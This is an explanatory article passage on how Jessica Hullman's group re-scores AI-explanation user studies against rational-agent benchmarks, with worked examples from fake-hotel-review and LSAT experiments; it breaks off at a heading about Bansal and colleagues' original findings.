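# Reanalyses of AI explanation user studies against rational-agent benchmarks

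## How an experiment is re-scored against an ideal decision-maker

In an AI explanation user study, people make decisions with help from an AI system's predictions, and some of them, chosen at random, also see explanations of those predictions. An explanation here means any extra display that a computer derives from the case and the prediction, such as highlighted words, a few similar cases, or a paragraph of reasoning by a language model. The researchers compare the average scores of people who saw explanations and people who didn't. Since 2024, a group of computer scientists around Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University has reanalyzed data from several such experiments and also compared the participants' scores with the score that an ideal decision-maker could have earned from the same information.

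The ordinary comparison measures what Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, call the behavioral value of an explanation:

$$\Delta_{\text{behavioral}} = B - B_{\neg E}$$

$B$ is the average score of people who see the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ is the average score of people who see only the case and the AI's prediction. Because people are randomly assigned to the two groups, the difference between these averages is the causal effect of showing the explanation, but it is often close to zero.

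The best-known evidence for this is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. (Guo, Ustun and Hullman mistakenly cite it as covering 370 studies.) People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or AI alone. Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers might put less emphasis on explanations.

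An update for generative AI complicates this slightly. For *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Human-AI teams again did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone, now by 0.35 standard deviations, but experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That analysis was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. It also measures gains against people who had no AI, so it cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

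An experiment may find no effect because the information that the explanation could have helped people use was of little value for the decision, or because people already had it. In either case, no display would have raised their scores. Alternatively, the information may have been valuable but people failed to use it, in which case a better display or some training might help. Jessica Hullman complains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post on the framework, that null results leave readers to guess whether the explanation or the task was at fault.

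In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people judged from a short profile whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Everyone saw a prediction by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three of the four groups also read a narrative by the same model supporting the prediction, written in a neutral, a mildly persuasive or an extremely persuasive style. Accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.44). Readers of the neutral narratives followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, and in an exploratory breakdown the narratives seemed to raise following at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. This could mean that people misused the narratives or that the narratives held no clue to which predictions were wrong, and the accuracy figures are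 consistent with both explanations.

The null result also does not hold for every task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found no gain from language-model explanations on visual puzzles. But on questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, people who saw a prediction with an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5% right, against 48.5% for people who saw the prediction alone. The AI was right on 60%. The groups had only 20 people each, but the difference is large. So something about the task affects whether explanations help, and comparing people with an ideal decision-maker is a way to measure what it is.

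### The decision problem, its floor and its ceiling

The first step is to write the experiment as a decision problem. The state $s$ is the fact that nobody knows at the moment of choice. The decision-maker chooses an action $a$ from a set of actions and receives a score $u(a,s)$, which depends on the action and the state. A signal $v$ is anything the decision-maker can observe before acting, such as the case itself, the AI's prediction, an explanation or another person's answer. The joint distribution $p(v,s)$ gives the probability of seeing signal $v$ together with state $s$.

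Guo, Ustun and Hullman use the example of a physician deciding whether to order an invasive biopsy. The state is whether the patient has the disease. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise, and doing nothing scores a constant, say 0.5. The signals are a chest X-ray, a model's risk score and an explanation of that score. With these numbers, an ideal physician orders the biopsy exactly when the probability of disease is above one half.

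In most of the experiments, the score is accuracy, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When participants report a probability instead, the researchers need a proper scoring rule, under which people maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One example is the Brier, or quadratic, score, which penalizes the squared distance between the reported probability and the outcome.

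The ceiling, or rational-agent benchmark, is the expected score of an ideal Bayesian agent who knows the joint distribution, sees the signal, updates to the correct probabilities and takes the best action:

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[u(a,s)\mid V=v\right]\right]$$

Nobody who sees only these signals can do better on average. The no-information baseline is the best that the same agent could do with one fixed action, knowing only how common each state is:

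$$R_\varnothing = \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[u(a,s)\right]$$

If 70% of cases are negative and the score is accuracy, this baseline is 0.70, because anyone can get that score by always answering "negative". The value of information of a signal is the difference between the ceiling and the baseline, $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$, in units of the score. The value of an additional signal $Z$ is $R_{V\cup Z} - R_V$. The behavioral loss is the difference between the ceiling and the score people actually achieved, $R_V - B$.

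Using hospital records for the biopsy example, Guo, Ustun and Hullman estimate the value of all the case information at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. They recommend calculating this number before recruiting participants. If even a perfect reader of the X-rays would hardly beat a fixed rule, the task cannot show that explanations help, however good they are.

The ideal agent that sets the ceiling knows how signals relate to outcomes, which participants often have no way to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found only ten with conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people saw explanations without such feedback, teams scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better of human and AI.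 With feedback they scored 0.30 above it, although that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern is only a correlation. Participants in the study by Marusich and colleagues also received feedback on every case, yet the narratives did not improve their accuracy. Still, part of a behavioral loss may reflect what participants had no chance to learn rather than a failure to notice the information they were shown.

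The ceiling also depends on the score. A commenter on Hullman's post imagined an AI counselor that rightly advises a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. The counselor explains that the department mistreats women, and some students might then enroll out of indignation. If decisions are scored by regret, the explanation would make those students' decisions worse, yet many people would think they were owed it. The reanalyses take the score as given, but Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have specified the wrong decision problem.

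### A second baseline, and where the method came from

The first reanalyses of AI-advice experiments used a different floor. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, wanted to know about complementary performance, that is, whether a human with AI advice scores higher than either the human or the AI alone. Their floor is therefore the better-of-two baseline, the score from always handing in the AI's answer or always handing in the human's own unaided answer, whichever is higher:

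$$R_{\text{two}} = \max\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[u(y^{H},s)\right],\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(y^{AI},s)\right]\right\}$$

Here $y^{H}$ is the human's answer and $y^{AI}$ the AI's. Their ideal agent is also more constrained. It sees the case and both answers, but can only choose which of the two to submit. The 2025 framework lets the agent take any action and returns to the no-information baseline. The same experiment can thus yield a large "value" under one framework and a tiny one under the other, so a percentage of available value means little unless the reader knows which baseline was used.

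In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information, $V_1$, is at least as good as another, $V_2$, for every possible decision whenever someone holding $V_1$ could produce $V_2$ from it, by a calculation or by adding noise, without knowing anything more about the state. $V_2$ is then called a garbling of $V_1$. For problems with two states, later work showed that it is enough to check a family of simple scoring rules, each with a single threshold probability at which the agent switches actions. If $V_1$ has the higher ceiling at every threshold, it has the higher ceiling for every score. This helps when nobody can say exactly how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss.

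Re-scoring user studies in this way began in research on charts. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) builds on ideal observer analysis, which perception researchers use to compare human observers with a Bayesian one. It adds the no-information baseline so that scores have a floor as well as a ceiling. The paper's hypothetical example is an experiment about salting a parking lot. A participant loses 10 points for salting when there is no frost and 100 for failing to salt before one. The forecast low temperature always has a mean of 5°C, but its spread takes one of four values. Someone who ignores the forecast does best by never salting, and averages −7.96 points. If a chart shows the spread, an ideal reader salts for the two widest values and averages −5.69, so the chart is worth 2.27 points. A chart of the mean alone is worth nothing, since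 the mean never changes.

They then convert points into pay, at a dollar per trial plus or minus a cent per point. A perfect reader would earn 94.3 cents per trial, and someone who never looked at the chart would earn 92 cents. Participants would have almost no reason to look at the chart, so a null result would be due to the design.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

It would be natural to measure the potential of an explanation by giving it to the ideal agent and seeing how far the ceiling rises. Guo, Ustun and Hullman prove that it does not rise at all. Write $X$ for the case, $\hat{Y}$ for the prediction and $Z$ for the explanation. Their Proposition 1 is

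$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z} = R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}$$

The explanation is a function of the case and the prediction, $z = \mathcal{E}(\hat{y},x)$, so anyone who has both can compute it. By Blackwell's theorem, an agent who sees only the case and the prediction therefore does at least as well as one who also sees the explanation. The second agent can ignore the explanation, so it does at least as well as the first, and their best expected scores are equal. Once an agent has seen $x$ and $\hat{y}$, the explanation doesn't change any of the probabilities it assigns. It also follows that if the agent sees everything the model took as input, the prediction adds nothing, and $R_{X\cup\hat{Y}} = R_X$.

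An ideal agent already knows what every feature of an X-ray implies about disease, so a heat map of the features that a model weighed most doesn't help it. Similar cases and a trace of the model's internal computations don't help either, as long as they follow from the case and the prediction. A rationale written by someone who had seen the answer key could help, because it would add information about the state that the case and the prediction don't contain.

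Explanations might still help people considerably, because people fall short of the ideal in ways that an explanation might repair. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two kinds of imperfect agent who could benefit. The first perceives the case imperfectly, like a reader who skims a long text or a doctor who misses a faint shadow. For this agent, a highlighted phrase may be an easier way to reach the right probabilities than the full case. The second has the right probabilities but chooses erratically, and may use the explanation to judge whether to trust the prediction, for example by checking whether the highlighted features ought to matter. Someone with no idea how features, predictions and outcomes are connected can't use an explanation in either way, and needs direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

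So whoever believes that explanations help is assuming that people leave some of the information in the case unused. The most that an explanation could unlock is everything the case contains, and for this reason the 2025 framework defines the theoretic value of explanation as $R_X - R_\varnothing$, a quantity in which no particular explanation appears. To compare explanations, the framework splits it in two:

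$$R_X - R_\varnothing = (R_Z - R_\varnothing) + (R_X - R_Z)$$

The first part is what an ideal agent could gain from the explanation alone, without seeing the case. The second is the remaining value, which the decision-maker has to get from the case. In the biopsy example, the first part was small for all four explanations tested (two that score the importance of features and two that show similar patients). The authors warn that ranking explanations by the size of this part may not match how well they work with people. An explanation that gives an ideal agent little information might still direct a person to the relevant part of an X-ray.

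### People's answers as a signal

An explanation can only add something for people who have not used the information already. To check for that, the researchers collect people's unaided answers $A^H$ and hand them to the ideal agent as one more signal. The human-complementary information in a signal $Z$ is whatever still raises the ceiling after that:

$$R_{A^H\cup Z} - R_{A^H}$$

Replacing $Z$ with the whole case gives the most that any explanation could add beyond what people's answers already contain. People sometimes know things that the recorded data leave out, as a doctor who has met the patient might. If adding their answers, $A^H$, to the recorded features raises the ceiling, the higher ceiling is the correct one to use.

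$R_{A^H}$ is the score that an ideal agent would earn by reading people's answers, not the score that people earned themselves. The agent corrects every systematic error in the answers. If a participant confuses the two buttons in a balanced yes-or-no task and gets 30% right, the agent reverses each answer and gets 70%. If a forecaster says "90%" about events that happen 60% of the time, the agent reads each "90%" as 60%, so the overconfidence doesn't lower the score. When the score is accuracy, answers that are usually right can still have an information value of zero. Suppose only one patient in ten is ill, and a diagnostician is right 75% of the time about both the ill and the healthy. Even after a diagnosis of "ill", the patient is more likely healthy, so the agent does best to ignore the diagnoses and call everyone healthy, which scores 0.90.

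Wu and colleagues split the shortfall between the ceiling and the participants' actual score into two parts to diagnose its cause. Belief loss, $(R_V - R_{A^H})/\Delta$, is the distance from the ceiling to the recalibrated score. It arises when participants respond alike to cases that call for different responses. Optimization loss, $(R_{A^H} - B)/\Delta$, is the distance from the recalibrated score to the actual one. It arises when participants' answers reflect the information but participants do not turn it into good choices. The split is crude for yes-or-no answers, because people with quite different beliefs can give the same answer.

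A signal with no human-complementary information could still raise people's scores by helping them make better use of the information their answers already contain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman note an extreme case, in which people start below the no-information baseline and then gain more from an explanation than the entire value of the case information. They attribute this to poor task design, since telling participants how common each outcome is would also have helped. A calculated value near zero is good evidence that an explanation has no new information to offer people, but it does not prove that the explanation cannot help them.

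### A worked example

Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, both answers are equally common, and the score is accuracy. The AI is right on 80% of cases and the person on 70%. A program sorts the cases with a colored flag. Two thirds get a green flag, and on these the AI is right 90% of the time. One third get a red flag, and on these it is right 60% of the time. The person is right 70% of the time under either color, and within each color the two make their errors independently. The ideal agent knows all these rates but does not see the cases themselves. (If it did, it could work out the flag on its own, and Proposition 1 would apply.)

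| What the ideal agent sees | Ceiling without the flag | Ceiling with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The person's answer | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The AI's prediction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both answers | 0.80 | 0.833 |

The flag has no value alone, because its color doesn't indicate the right answer. It also adds nothing to the AI's prediction, because the AI is right more often than not even on red cases, so the agent follows it whatever the flag shows. The flag changes a decision only when the agent has both the AI's prediction and the person's answer. On red cases the person is right 70% of the time, more often than the AI, so the agent switches to the person there and follows the AI elsewhere, for an accuracy of $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.7 = 0.833$. A signal's value therefore depends on which other signals are available, and a researcher who tested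 the flag only alongside the AI's prediction would discard it.

The value of all the signals together also depends on the choice of baseline. It is 0.333 when measured from the no-information baseline and 0.033 when measured from the better-of-two baseline.

Some researchers use a much higher ceiling. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used data from an experiment on product reviews and law-exam questions to compare participants with "oracle selection", which takes the AI's answer whenever it is right. Participants realized only 21–38% of the available gain. In the example, an oracle would score 0.94, since the AI and the person are both wrong on just 6% of cases. But no one can achieve the last 0.107, from 0.833 to 0.94, because no signal the agent sees distinguishes the red cases where the AI is right from those where it is wrong. A person who improves from 0.70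 to 0.80 has realized 42% of the oracle's gain but 75% of the gain that the signals allow.

The 2024 framework also splits the behavioral loss by cause. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is that people should accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues object that this produces contradictions, and they begin instead from how often someone sides with the AI when the two answers differ:

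$$\gamma = \Pr\left[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI}\neq y^{H}\right]$$

They then imagine an ideal agent who has to side with the AI at that same rate but may choose the cases, starting with those where the AI has the largest advantage. Call its score $R^m(\gamma)$. The reliance loss is what the rate costs, and the discrimination loss is what comes from following the AI on the wrong cases at that rate:

$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R^m(\gamma)}{\Delta}, \qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R^m(\gamma) - B}{\Delta}$$

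In the 2024 paper $\Delta$ is the distance from the better-of-two baseline to the ceiling.

In the example, the two answers differ on 38% of cases. The ideal agent chooses the AI's answer whenever the flag is green, which is about 60% of the disagreements. A person who also chooses the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements, but picks those cases at random, gets just over half of the disagreements right. Both answers are right on another 56% of cases, so this person's total score is about 0.76, which is lower than the AI's score alone. The reliance loss is zero because the person chooses the AI's answer as often as the ideal agent does. The whole shortfall of 0.074 is therefore discrimination loss, or 2.2 when divided by the available gain of 0.033.

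Someone who sides with the AI in 80% of disagreements, again at random, scores 0.78. The usual definition gives conflicting answers in this case. The team does worse than the AI alone, which suggests too little reliance, but accepting wrong advice causes errors on 11.2% of cases and rejecting right advice on only 4.8%, which suggests too much. The split attributes 0.017 of the shortfall to how often the person follows the AI and 0.037 to which cases they follow it on. Following the AI more often would raise this person's score, up to 0.80 if they followed it every time. Gaining the last 0.033 requires treating a red flag differently from a green one.

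## Fake hotel reviews, re-scored twice

Hullman's group applied both of its frameworks to an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The two results seem to conflict at first. In 2024 the group concluded that, in this experiment, people and AI together could do very little better than the AI alone. In the 2025 paper it concluded that the explanations contained a good deal of information that people lacked, and that people did better with them.

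### The original experiment

*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018) used 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other half were fakes written by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The AI was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Lai and Tan trained it on 80% of the reviews, and it classified 87% of the remaining 320 correctly.

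The participants, also Mechanical Turk workers, each judged 20 of those 320 reviews after three practice reviews with the answers given. Each condition had 80 participants, who made 1,600 judgments, five per review. Participants earned a dollar plus two cents per right answer.

One kind of explanation was a heatmap that highlighted the review's ten words with the largest weights in blue, with darker shades for larger weights. Lai and Tan did not show whether a word counted toward "genuine" or "fake", because that would have given away the prediction. The other kind was a pair of similar reviews from the training data, one genuine and one fake, both labeled.

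| What participants saw with the review | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's prediction | 61.9% |
| The prediction and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The prediction and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The prediction and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Without help, people did about as well as chance. Without the model's prediction, heatmaps raised accuracy slightly but significantly over the control group, and similar reviews did not. Showing the prediction raised accuracy much more, and adding an explanation raised it further.

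Lai and Tan also measured what they call trust, the share of reviews on which a participant gave the same answer as the AI. To test whether people respond to any highlighting, they showed another group the prediction with as many words highlighted at random as in the real heatmap. Trust was 73.4% in that group and 78.7% with the real heatmap (p < 0.001), but even random highlights raised trust significantly above its level with the prediction alone. In Guo and colleagues' summary, the conditions rank in the same order on accuracy and trust, from lowest to highest: the prediction alone, random heatmaps, similar reviews, real heatmaps and the accuracy statement.

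Lai and Tan assumed that ethics and law require a person to make such decisions. They asked how much a machine could help without taking over, rather than looking for teams that beat the machine. They liked the heatmap because it improved accuracy nearly as much as the 87% statement while pushing people toward the AI less openly.

### Choosing between two answers

In 2024, Guo and colleagues re-scored the five conditions in which participants saw a prediction. For each review, their ideal agent submitted either the AI's answer or a person's unaided answer. The better-of-two baseline was the AI's accuracy, 0.87, and no group of participants came near it. The ceiling was only slightly higher than this baseline. Guo and colleagues concluded that the design was poorly suited to studying complementary performance because the AI was so much better than the people.

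Lai and Tan's averages alone show why the ceiling is low. When the person and the AI agree, the agent has only one answer to choose from, so it gets a review wrong whenever both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens on 0.13 × 0.489, or about 6%, of reviews. An agent that picked the right answer in every disagreement would then score 0.94, which is 0.07 more than the AI alone. No method of estimating the ceiling could put it much higher unless people were unusually good on the reviews that the AI got wrong.

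The same averages allow a rough estimate of where participants lost points. Unaided answers match the AI's on about half of the reviews. People who saw a heatmap gave the AI's answer 78.7% of the time. Assuming they kept their own answer whenever the AI agreed with it, they sided with the AI in about 57% of disagreements. An ideal agent that sided with the AI at the same rate, but chose perfectly when to do so, would score about 0.79. On these assumptions, about 0.15 of the heatmap group's 0.21 shortfall comes from following the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and about 0.06 from following it on the wrong reviews (discrimination loss).

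Guo and colleagues' own calculation supports the main point. In every condition, even an ideal agent that followed the AI only as often as participants did scored below the AI alone, so participants could not have matched the AI however well they chose when to overrule it. The money at stake was also small, since a typical participant in the heatmap group would have earned about six cents more by copying all 20 of the AI's predictions.

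The clearest contrast was between the heatmap and the accuracy statement. Reliance loss was similar in these two groups, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. This fits Lai and Tan's observation that people in all five groups followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but that the difference was clearly significant with the accuracy statement (p < 0.001) and not significant with the real heatmap.

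Guo and colleagues suggest that the statement helped because, unlike a heatmap, it showed people how the AI's answers relate to the truth. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the 87% figure is the same for every review and so doesn't indicate which predictions are wrong. The figure could still help indirectly if people who know that the AI is usually right disagree with it only on the reviews they feel surest about, but the experiment doesn't test this.

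The split into two losses is also less certain than the verdict on the AI alone, because it depends on knowing when a participant's own answer would have differed from the AI's. Lai and Tan's data can't show that, since each person took part in only one condition and those who saw predictions never gave unaided answers. Guo and colleagues model the missing answer as a draw from the answers people give to that review, which here can only come from the control group's five answers per review. They also describe the result a little inconsistently. They report in the text that the conditions differ in both losses, but note beside their chart that reliance loss did not differ significantly between explanation conditions.

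They calculated the highest possible ceiling by treating each review as unique. *A Statistical Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same paper, repeats the analysis after grouping similar reviews. This lowers the ceiling but leads to the same conclusions.

The re-scoring leaves Lai and Tan's findings intact. All the groups had the same AI and the same set of reviews, so comparing them with a common floor and ceiling doesn't change their order. The re-scoring also shows that even the best group would have done better by deferring to the AI on every review.

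### Choosing between genuine and fake

In the 2025 paper, Guo, Ustun and Hullman let the ideal agent itself label each review "genuine" or "fake". Half the reviews are fake, so the no-information baseline is 0.50.

They then asked how much of the review text's value an explanation contains. Similar reviews and heatmaps each provided about 0.4 to 0.5 of that value to an agent who saw only the explanation, without the review. Heatmaps can provide this value without showing any labels because the ideal agent knows which words are typical of fake reviews, whereas participants had only three practice reviews to learn that from.

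For an agent who already has people's answers, which is the more relevant case, the explanations contained 26% to 39% of the information that the text adds to those answers.

These shares can be converted back into accuracy. Guo, Ustun and Hullman put the value of people's answers at about 0.1, or about 0.2 of the total, so the total must be around 0.5. That would put the ceiling close to perfect accuracy, well above the classifier's 87%. They estimated the ceiling by grouping similar reviews, so it is less reliable than a simple average of right answers. If it is correct, an explanation alone would raise the ideal agent's accuracy from 0.50 to between 0.70 and 0.75. People's answers alone would raise it to about 0.60, and adding an explanation would raise it by another 0.10 to 0.16.

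The "decisions without the explanation" probably came from people who saw the AI's prediction, not from the control group. In a yes-or-no task with equally common answers, an ideal agent gains 0.011 from the control group's answers, which were right 51.1% of the time, and 0.119 from the answers of people who saw the prediction, which were right 61.9% of the time. The second figure is much closer to the value of 0.1. Using these people's answers makes sense because they are also the reference group for the measured effect of explanations.

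The measured effects were all clearly positive. Compared with the prediction alone, heatmaps raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), similar reviews by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11), and random heatmaps by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10).

Guo, Ustun and Hullman find these gains consistent with the low value of people's own answers. People were bad at spotting fakes, the explanations held information that their answers lacked, and their scores rose. In the same paper's reanalysis of product reviews, where explanations added almost nothing to people's answers, scores hardly changed. The gains of 0.10 and 0.08 for real heatmaps and similar reviews are also plausible in size, since they are about what an ideal agent could gain by adding an explanation to people's answers, or a little less.

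The calculated shares don't describe exactly what participants saw. Lai and Tan's data set does not record the explanations, so Guo, Ustun and Hullman generated new ones from the instructions in the original paper. How closely these match the originals varies:

- For the heatmaps, they describe picking the ten words with the largest absolute weights, as Lai and Tan did. With the same classifier this should give the same words. (Elsewhere in the paper they attribute the heatmaps to LIME, a general method that approximates a model's behavior near a single case. For a linear classifier it may well pick similar words, but not necessarily the same ones.)
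- For the similar reviews, Lai and Tan chose the nearest genuine review and the nearest fake one. Guo, Ustun and Hullman chose the nearest review with the same predicted label and the nearest with the other predicted label. This will often be the same pair.
- For the random heatmaps, they drew ten new words from each review. These can't be the words that participants saw, except by luck.

The measured gains are unaffected, because they come directly from participants' answers.

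### Why both verdicts can be true

Both agents could read the reviews, so access to the text doesn't explain why the second agent found more value. Guo and colleagues included the text among the first agent's signals because two yes-or-no answers alone would have given too little information for a meaningful ceiling. The agents differ in the choice each has to make, which changes the floor far more than the ceiling.

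| | 2024 re-scoring | 2025 re-scoring |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent chooses | The person's answer or the AI's | "Genuine" or "fake" |
| Best fixed choice | Always the AI | Always the same label |
| Floor | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Ceiling (rough) | At most 0.94 | Close to 1 |
| Value above the floor (rough) | At most 0.07 | About 0.5 |

In the first calculation, the agent chooses between sources, so it can always follow the AI without reading anything and score 0.87. In the second, it chooses between labels, so it has to read the AI's prediction before it can follow it. The first calculation's floor therefore already includes the information in the AI's predictions, while the second counts that information as part of the value still to be gained. The heatmap group's score of 0.725 is far below the first calculation's floor but nearly halfway from the second's floor to its ceiling.

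The first calculation is the right one for judging whether adding a person makes the AI's decisions more accurate, and for these reviews adding a person hardly helps. Lai and Tan assumed that a person makes the decision. Under that assumption, the question is how much the person's score can improve, and there is a lot of room. A paper that reported only the 2025 figures could lead readers to think that explanations had made these teams effective, even though every team did worse than the classifier alone.

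### Highlighting words at random

Highlights on random words produced a gain of 0.07, about two thirds of the gain from real heatmaps, and the intervals for the two gains overlap. This is evidence against the explanation that heatmaps worked by pointing people to telling words.

The two gains may differ even though their intervals overlap. With 1,600 judgments in each group, the advantage of real heatmaps over random ones is roughly 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.03, so the true advantage could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.06. This margin is probably too narrow, because it treats all judgments as independent even though each person made 20.

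An ideal agent who had not seen a review could learn something from ten randomly highlighted words, because they are a sample of its text. But participants could read the whole review, and the random highlights gave them no guidance about which words to weigh.

A simpler explanation is that any highlighting made the AI look more credible, so people followed it more. In this task, that is enough to raise scores. If people give the AI's answer on a share $t$ of reviews, regardless of whether it is right, their accuracy is

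$$0.87\,t + 0.13\,(1-t) = 0.13 + 0.74\,t$$

Each percentage point increase in how often people follow the model's prediction adds about three quarters of a point of accuracy, whatever their reason for following it. Lai and Tan found that participants shown real heatmaps followed the prediction on 78.7% of reviews. The formula gives 71.2% accuracy at that rate, and participants got 72.5% right. With random heatmaps, participants followed the prediction on 73.4% of reviews, for which the formula gives 67.3% accuracy, and they got about 69% right. By the formula, people who saw the prediction alone scored as if they followed it on 66% of reviews. Going from 66% to 78.7% would add about 9 points of accuracy, so blind following can account for most of the 10.6-point gain from real heatmaps.

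Lai and Tan took the gap in trust between real and random heatmaps as a sign that people can interpret the highlighted weights, beyond "the placebo effect". Another possible explanation is that people find a prediction more persuasive when the highlights fall on meaningful words than when they fall on "the" and "of". If people had understood the highlights, they should have become better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The published averages imply that people with real heatmaps followed about 79% of right predictions and 74% of wrong ones. With random heatmaps, they followed about 74% of right predictions and two thirds of wrong ones. Real heatmaps therefore seem to have increased how often people followed wrong predictions at least as much as right ones. This is suggestive at best, because the figures for wrong predictions rest on only about 200 judgments per group. Still,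 Lai and Tan's own test points the same way. People followed right predictions significantly more often than wrong ones with random heatmaps (p = 0.015), but the difference was not significant with real ones.

Lai and Tan's experiments with false accuracy statements make the persuasion account more plausible. Some groups read that the AI was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate, although its predictions were the same as before. Even the group that read "50%" scored significantly higher than people who saw the prediction without an accuracy figure. An AI that is right half the time on a balanced yes-or-no question is no better than guessing, so anyone who believed the statement had no reason to follow it. Yet people followed the AI more, and they did better because it was actually right 87% of the time. When Lai and Tan added that 50% means "correct 5 out of 10 times", people's accuracy fell by about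 7% and no longer differed significantly from that of people who saw only the prediction.

Two smaller results also fit. People who read the true accuracy statement finished fastest, averaging 8.3 minutes compared with about 11 overall, and had the best scores, which is more like deference than careful reading. In an exit survey, participants who said the hints had influenced them were significantly more accurate in three groups, including the one with random heatmaps. The survey counted the AI's prediction as a hint, so this may only mean that people who followed the AI did well.

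The best evidence that the highlights carried usable information comes from the groups that saw no prediction. People who saw heatmaps did slightly better than the control group, even though they had no prediction to follow. One participant said they noticed that a fake practice review was full of "my" and "I", and then looked for the same pattern. Lai and Tan suspect that this improvement might not have happened without the practice reviews. They also had no group that saw random highlights without a prediction, so highlighting may just have made people read more closely.

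Some of the gain from real heatmaps may well be due to what the highlighted words revealed, but the experiment doesn't show how much, and highlighting random words produced most of the gain. The 2025 calculation doesn't settle this, because it leaves out the prediction when it measures what an explanation adds to people's answers. The prediction was the largest source of unused information. Anyone could have scored 0.87 by following it, but people who saw it without an explanation scored 0.62. A display that only got people to follow the prediction more often could raise scores as much as the heatmaps did, even if it contained no information of its own.

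To separate the two accounts, researchers would need an AI about as accurate as the participants. Following it more often would leave scores roughly unchanged, so an explanation could raise scores only by helping people choose when to follow the AI.

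## Law-exam questions and product reviews

In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that anything that got people to follow it more often would have raised their scores. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) avoided this problem by using questions on which the AI and people did about equally well. Explanations made no detectable difference to scores, and the researchers suspected that the explanations had made people accept the AI's answers too readily. Hullman's group later re-scored the law-exam questions with its 2024 framework and the product reviews with its 2025 framework, and explained the lack of improvement differently.

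### Matching the AI to the participants

Bansal and colleagues began with eight earlier experiments, including Lai and Tan's, in which explanations had brought people's decisions closer to the AI's level, but the AI alone still did better. They saw two possible reasons. When an AI is much more accurate than people, people may also get nearly all of its mistaken cases wrong, which leaves few mistakes for them to catch. Or explanations may be bad at helping people catch mistakes. An AI only as accurate as people should leave more mistakes to catch, so if explanations still failed, the second reason would look more likely.

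Matching also removes the reward for blind trust, because following an equally accurate AI more often doesn't raise scores by itself.

In two of the three tasks, participants judged whether a review was mostly positive or mostly negative. In the third, they answered four-option logical-reasoning questions from an LSAT preparation book. The AI for each task was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The researchers measured how well people did alone, then picked items on which the AI had similar accuracy.

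| Task | Items | Unaided people (pilot) | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Amazon book reviews | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| LSAT questions | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 Mechanical Turk workers and report about 100 participants in each group after screening. (The LSAT numbers are inconsistent, because they report that 35% of 508 recruits passed the screening, which is 178 people, too few for several groups of 100.) Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. On the reviews they earned five cents per right answer, plus 50 cents for scoring above 90% or a dollar for scoring above 95%. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn a bonus by copying it.

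One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's prediction and its confidence in that prediction. The other groups saw these and an explanation as well:

- The top-1 explanation supported only the AI's preferred answer.
- The top-2 explanation supported each of the AI's two most likely answers.
- The adaptive explanation was a top-1 explanation when the AI was confident and a top-2 explanation when it wasn't.

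For the reviews, each explanation highlighted the phrases that LIME had picked out as important to the prediction. Another group saw adaptive highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand, which the paper calls expert explanations. For the LSAT, the researchers found no program that could write a sensible argument, so one of them shortened the book's explanation of each right answer to at most two sentences and wrote arguments in the same style for the wrong answers. When the AI was wrong, participants therefore read an argument for a wrong answer that had been written to sound plausible.

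### The original findings

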